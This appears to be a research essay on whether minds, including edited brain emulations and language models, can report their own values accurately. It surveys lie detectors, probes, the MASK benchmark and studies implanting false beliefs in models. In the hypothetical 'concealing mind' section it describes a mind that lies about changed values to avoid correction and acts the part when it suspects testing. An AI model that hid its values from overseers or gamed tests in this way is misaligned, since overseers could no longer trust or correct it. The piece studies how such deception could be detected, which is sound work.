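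Juskenaite and colleagues doubt that a failure to update is the main cause. They cite a study by Haroun Jedidi and colleagues (2014), in which people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease reported about as much change in their personalities over the previous ten years as healthy people did. The patients' descriptions of their current personalities also differed from their relatives' descriptions of what they were like now and in the past, so they were probably not just repeating an old self-description.

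Comparing the two illnesses supports the same conclusion. People with Alzheimer's disease have much worse memories than people in the early stages of frontotemporal dementia, but they usually judge their own personalities more accurately. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that patients like K.R. can still sense how they would act but no longer understand how that behaviour affects other people. Such a patient might correctly predict walking away from a crying friend but not see this as cold.

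In the first explanation, the patient relies on a description that used to be true, while in the second, the patient makes a new judgment and gets it wrong. Either could produce a sincere error, and the questionnaire results don't show which one occurred. Both studies measured personality traits, although some, such as cold-heartedness, are close to what people mean by values.

### Whether part of the mind knows better

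Some theories of self-deception would complicate the claim that these speakers are simply mistaken. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued in 2011 that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A person who believes their own falsehood shows none of the nervousness or effort that might give a liar away. On this view, people sometimes retain the truth outside awareness while consciously believing something more convenient. In other cases, they never learn the truth because they avoid looking for it or interpret the evidence with bias.

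Choice blindness is an imperfect test of this theory because the experimenter supplies the falsehood and the participant gains little by believing it. It can still show whether a trace of the original choice survives. The participants who praised a solemn-looking woman's smile were apparently still drawing on the face they had chosen. In Strandberg's experiments, more than half of the supposedly reversed opinions had returned to their original side within a week. People may have kept the original opinion all along or worked it out again from other beliefs the experiment had not touched.

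*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) goes further and claims "unconscious detection of self-deception". People in Argentina were less confident in political answers that the researchers had altered than in unaltered ones, even when they did not notice the alteration. They may have registered the mismatch unconsciously. But people are more likely to overlook changes to opinions they were already unsure of, which would also lower average confidence in the answers whose alteration went unnoticed. In the experiment with jam and tea, unnoticed switches did not affect people's confidence.

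The evidence from dementia gives the theory little support. Patients may describe themselves too favourably, as a self-deceiver would, but damage to the brain areas involved in judging oneself could produce the same result without any motive. Jedidi's patients described themselves in ways that matched neither their past nor their present personalities, and they gave no sign of hiding an accurate self-description.

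A false report about a present value differs in one respect from a false memory of an event. The passer-by's brain may contain no trace of the stop sign, but if a person consistently chooses security over privacy, something in their brain must be producing those choices, whatever they say. This does not mean that they secretly believe they prefer security, because a person can have a tendency for years without ever forming a belief about it.

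## Whether a mind with altered values would pass

Illness or persuasion can change a person's values without the person noticing. Engineers who edited a brain emulation could change its values far more abruptly. They would need to find out what they had changed, and the obvious way would be to ask the emulation.

### Emulations and edits

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how engineers might build an emulation by scanning a particular brain in detail and turning the scan into a software model. An emulation reproduces the brain's internal workings, while a simulation reproduces only the results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true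 emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. This is a little optimistic, since an accurate emulation would also reproduce false memories. An emulation of the passer-by would remember a yield sign, just as the passer-by does.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced whole-organism model is of a roundworm. It reproduces basic movements but cannot learn, and it does not represent any particular worm.

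Proponents such as Sandberg and Bostrom mention neuroscience experiments and human enhancement as reasons to edit an emulation. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests altering the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive, and operators could copy those.

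An edit could also change values by accident. Shulman warns that competition might force people to adopt alterations that raise productivity at the risk of insanity or changed values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon says that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". Errors in the original model could have a similar effect. According to the memo, the rules by which brain connections change over hours and days will be especially hard to get right. If these rules are slightly wrong, an emulation might be recognizably the same person but have a different personality, as can happen after long-term drug use.

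An emulation with altered values might still meet Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for success. They would count a model as an emulation of an individual if its activity resembled that of the person's brain more than that of any other brain, and it kept most of the person's memories and skills. An emulation that had stopped caring about privacy could meet that standard. They also think people could build an emulation without understanding how the brain's parts produce its behaviour. Engineers might therefore know which connections they had altered without knowing how this had affected the emulation's values.

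Shulman proposes giving copies of an emulation exhaustive psychological tests, putting them in staged situations and observing their software directly. Salamon adds that operators could restart the same person from a saved copy and test them again. Both see emulations as a possible route to safer AI, partly because an emulation would start with human values. But in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who took up the subject mainly for AI safety is now less certain of that reason. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls the safety case weak and says that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI.

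Neither Shulman nor Salamon discusses an emulation that passes its tests because it is sincerely wrong about itself. A comment on *A world of competing human emulations* covers a related question, whether people would endorse changes to their own values. The commenter guesses that about 70% of such approval is circular, because people judge their new values by those same values, and that another 20% comes from justifying their decisions afterwards. But people could endorse a change and still describe it accurately. The worry about sincere misreporting is therefore an inference from the evidence on human self-knowledge and from what deception tests measure.

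### Three edited minds

Suppose engineers emulate a woman who has always put privacy above security. They edit the emulation to improve its concentration, and as a side effect it now chooses security in most situations where the two conflict. An investigator asks which it cares about more and whether that has changed. The edit could have produced any of these minds:

- A **concealing mind** knows that it now prefers security. It says that it prefers privacy and always has, because it expects the engineers to reverse the edit if they find out.
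- An **outdated mind** gives the same answers but believes them.
- A **revised mind** says, correctly, that it prefers security. It also says that it always has, and believes this.

A mind that noticed the change and reported it would pose no problem for the investigator.

Only the concealing mind intends to deceive. The outdated mind makes a sincere error about its present values, much as K.R. did about her personality. The revised mind has a false memory of its past values, like the students who forgot they had once taken the other side on busing.

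The result may depend on how the mind answers questions about itself. If it consults a stored self-description that the edit did not change, it will describe its old values. If it imagines a choice and notices which option it prefers, it will describe its present values correctly, but may assume that it always had them. A mind with an outdated self-description might also update it after some weeks of watching itself choose security, without realizing that anything had changed.

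Calling the outdated mind mistaken assumes its choices reveal its values. If it regretted choosing security and tried to resist, it might be right about its values, like the smoker who values their health. So suppose instead that it calmly chooses security and defends each choice, yet still says privacy comes first.

### What each check could find

The table sets each mind against four checks. It assumes a deception test that works perfectly, which no real one does.

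| | Ideal test of intent to deceive | Test of whether a memory is true | Comparison with a copy from before the edit | Observed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concealing mind** | Fails | Of little use, because it remembers the past correctly and lies about the present | Same answers, different choices unless it acts the part | Contradict its answer unless it acts the part |
| **Outdated mind** | Passes | Of little use, because its error is about the present | Same answers, different choices | Contradict its answer |
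| **Revised mind** | Passes | Could expose the error in principle, but no existing test can do so reliably | Different answers and different choices | Fit its answer about the present and cannot show that it changed |

Sensory reactivation would help little with any of them. The passer-by's claim is about one sign seen on one occasion, so there is an original pattern of visual activity to look for. A value need not come from any one perceived event. The woman may have come to care about privacy gradually, through her upbringing, her reading and many small decisions, so no particular sight or sound has to return when she says she cares about it.

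She may well remember relevant events, such as refusing to give a shop her address. But the edit could leave that memory intact and change only her explanation, so that she blames the refusal on a rude shop assistant. A perfect memory test would then confirm that she refused, but she would still be wrong about what she used to value.

A copy of the emulation from before the edit would be much more useful, and nobody has such a copy of a human witness. It could also last. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve stored values for millions of years with very little chance of error, and that storing them in many places would protect them from local accidents. But if an earlier, unnoticed edit had already changed the emulation, error correction would preserve that change too.

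Interviewing both copies would expose the revised mind, because the earlier copy would say that it preferred privacy. The outdated mind gives the same answers as the earlier copy, so to detect it investigators would have to put both copies in the same situations and compare their choices. They should do this before asking either copy about its values, since a mind that has just said it values privacy may try to act consistently with that statement.

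A single different choice would mean little. Sandberg and Bostrom note that emulations of the same brain may behave differently because of noise or chaos. Suppose the earlier copy chooses security in 30% of test situations and the edited copy in 50%. With 100 independent trials each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.07

so the 20-point gap is about three standard errors. To detect a shift from 30% to 32% equally clearly, investigators would need over 9,000 trials for each copy. Repetition is more useful here than it was for the passer-by's faint memory, because a value is a tendency that shows itself across many choices. But so many trials could be expensive. By the memo's estimate, running one emulation at normal human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips.

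Investigators would also need to separate the effects of the edit from those of experience. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* points out that an emulation would tend to drift from the original person's state of mind over time. If the edited emulation had been running for a month, the fairest comparison would be with an unedited copy that had spent the month in similar circumstances.

The concealing mind is harder to catch by observing its choices, because it may choose privacy whenever it suspects that the engineers are watching. Restoring a saved state would erase its memory of earlier tests, but it might still recognize a staged situation. The outdated mind has no such reason to pretend, so observing choices should work best on this sincere mind, which a deception test would miss.

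### Passing "any" deception test

The outdated mind and the revised mind would both pass an ideal test of intent to deceive, since neither has that intent, but a sincerely mistaken mind might not pass every deception test.

Even a perfect deception test would miss minds that are sincerely wrong about their own values. Suppose that, of 1,000 edited emulations, 900 still prefer privacy and say so, 50 are concealing minds and 50 are outdated minds. The test would catch all 50 concealing minds, but the 50 outdated minds would pass. They would make up about 5% of the 950 emulations that passed, and more deception testing would not find them.

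Real tests also flag some honest answers as lies. If a test wrongly flagged 10% of honest answers, and these errors were independent, a sincere emulation would have only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of answering 20 questions without being flagged. That chance would be about the same whether or not its values had been altered, so the result would not help investigators tell an altered emulation from an unaltered one.

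The odds could differ if the mind were partly aware of the change. An outdated mind might begin to notice that its choices don't fit its words and feel less sure, but still give the old answer. A test sensitive to doubt or effort might then flag it, though by that point its sincerity would be a matter of degree. Even a mind with no doubts might have to override a leaning towards security to say "privacy". If that produced the kind of conflict fMRI lie detection looks for, the test could flag a sincere answer as a lie. This is speculative, because most of the relevant experiments involved facts and instructed lies rather than values.

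A concealed information test would show only whether a mind knew about the edit, not what it intended. An examiner could read out several dates, including the date of the edit. A concealing mind that knew the date might react to it, while an outdated mind that had never heard of the edit should not. But an emulation that knew about the edit and had kept its old values could react just as strongly.

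### Honesty and accuracy in language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, allow experiments that would be impossible on people. Researchers can save a model, alter it, compare it with the original and record every number it computes.

People dispute whether such a model has beliefs or intentions in the human sense. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a working definition: a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to answer otherwise. They built 1,500 examples around checkable facts, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In each, one prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model extracts the answers, and a program compares them. If *S* is the statement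 under pressure, *B* the belief and *T* the truth, then

lie: *S* ≠ *B*

inaccurate belief: *B* ≠ *T*

Evasive answers, and cases where the model shows no consistent belief, do not count as lies. The researchers wrote the examples so that a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, but they did not measure intent separately. The automatic scoring matched their labels on 86% of 150 hand-labeled examples.

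The researchers tested 30 models and listed individual lie rates for ten, ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date, but the relationship between honesty and accuracy is still informative. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60), so a test of factual knowledge would have been a poor guide to honesty.

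This method would score the outdated mind as honest because it says "privacy" both under pressure and in response to a neutral question, so *S* equals *B*. The mistake is that *B* differs from *T*, and a questionnaire about values has no answer key to show this. Ren and colleagues avoided subjective questions, which have no agreed truth. Investigators would have to estimate an edited mind's *T* from its choices.

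Lie detectors for language models have the same limitation. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and gives the answers to a classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on lies they had told GPT-3.5 to produce. It also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, and on lies that models told unprompted while playing a salesperson. But the detector relies on a model answering differently after it has lied, and the researchers' definition of lying excludes honest mistakes, so the detector should miss sincere errors.

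*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested lie detection on models that censor some of their answers. Asking the model to classify its own answer was one of the simplest methods and a strong baseline. Probes, which are classifiers that read the model's internal activity, were an alternative that took little compute. Self-classification can work when the model has information that contradicts its answer, as the concealing mind would. An outdated mind would judge its answer honest because it lacks that information.

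The researchers also trained two models to be more honest in general, which improved self-classification in one but not the other. They suggest such training may make models confess more readily, which could narrow the gap between their honest and deceptive answers. An emulation trained to admit its faults might likewise confess to changes that never happened.

### False beliefs put in by training

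Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, come closer to the case of an edited mind. They gave a language model false beliefs and tested how deeply it held them. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news to obviously false claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. In most experiments, they added one fact at a time to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

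They compared three methods. The first described the false fact in the model's instructions. The second made targeted changes to the model's internal connections. The third trained the model further on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the false fact for granted.

A model that falsely believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that belief in related tasks as well as repeat it. The researchers therefore gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that someone had just trained it on something false and asked what it really believed. Finally, they had a second model argue with it over four turns.

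The targeted changes worked poorly throughout. Written instructions influenced the related tasks, but the model often abandoned the belief when challenged. Beliefs from the artificial documents usually spread to related tasks and held up when challenged, unless the fact was absurd. In a test of six facts on another model, Qwen3-32B, the false beliefs held up even when the model first wrote out about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. In one example, it wrote that 350°F is the common advice but still gave 450°F as its answer. Careful reflection might therefore also fail to correct an outdated mind.

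Some of the beliefs appeared in answers to some questions but not others. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A partly aware mind might behave similarly, so investigators should ask about a value in several ways.

The researchers also trained a probe on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones, using 200 general knowledge questions. When they applied it to the implanted facts, it usually classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd falsehoods. In those cases, a lie detector that compared the model's statements with the probe would have found no conflict. But the probe gave similar results when the false fact was only in the instructions, even though the model often abandoned those beliefs when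 challenged. The probe may therefore detect what the model is currently treating as true rather than a settled belief.

A stricter probe did better. The team put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a smaller model. To these 40 they added 20 facts the model had already learned, then trained the probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones from the artificial documents, which were every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

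A successful detection does not prove that the model secretly disbelieved the fact. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference, so it may have partly detected how the belief got there. Such a trace could be valuable in an edited emulation because it might reveal an edit that the mind knew nothing about. The mind could still be sincere, since the trace would be evidence only of where the belief came from.

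The false facts that escaped detection suggest that the revised mind might escape it too. "I have always cared more about security" is a plausible claim about the past, closer to unremarkable news than to a false law of gravity. But the comparison is loose, because the woman's emulation would have a lifetime of memories that might contradict the claim, and Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test beliefs about values.

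### Models that describe their new behaviour

Other experiments suggest that an edited mind might report its new values correctly. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, then asked them to describe their predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. The models gave answers such as "Risk-seeking". Unlike in the outdated mind, the self-description had changed along with the behaviour.

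The model may not have examined itself. Training on risky choices could make it more likely to produce anything connected with risk, including the word. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues produced risky behaviour with a steering vector (a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity) and found that the self-description still changed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this as a sign of introspection, but a vector that promotes risky choices might also promote words about risk.

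An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options using randomly generated weights. If an option has attributes *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, its score is

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

where each weight *w* says how much that attribute counts. A model choosing a flat, for example, might give size three times the weight of price. The models could then report their weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made them better at it. Since the weights were random, a general association with a word like "risk" could not have supplied the numbers. This is the best evidence here that a trained change in preferences can reach a model's self-description, and that engineers might be able to improve such reports.

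However, a mind with altered values may not always describe them accurately. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a very small edit could reliably make a language model able to describe its own learned behavior. They used a rank-1 adapter, which changes a whole grid of connection strengths by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, this takes only 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of almost 17 million. But the resulting self-awareness was not universal, and the model represented it separately for different tasks. A correct answer from an emulation about how it values privacy might therefore not show that its answer about loyalty was also correct.

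### From language models to brains

The distinction between honesty and accuracy should also apply to emulations, because it depends on what a test compares, not on whether a brain or a language model holds the belief. The lie rates and how well particular probes work may not carry over, because they depend on how these models work and how developers trained them.

Engineers could record an emulation as completely as they can record a language model, but they would still have to interpret the recording. Slocum's stricter probe needed examples that the researchers already knew to be true or false. To train a similar probe for emulations, engineers might have to make known edits to many copies of a person, which would be hard to justify if emulations can suffer.

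Language models also lack much of what makes the outdated and revised minds plausible. The woman's emulation would have decades of memories and a self-description she had built from them. It would also keep learning from its own choices, so its answers might change in the weeks after an edit. Betley's question concerned only the model's disposition at the time, so it does not show whether a model can tell that its disposition has changed.

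Researchers could test this without an emulation. They could train a language model to favour security over privacy, then ask which it favours now and which it favoured before the training. They could check the first answer against the trained model's choices and the second against the choices of a saved copy of the original.
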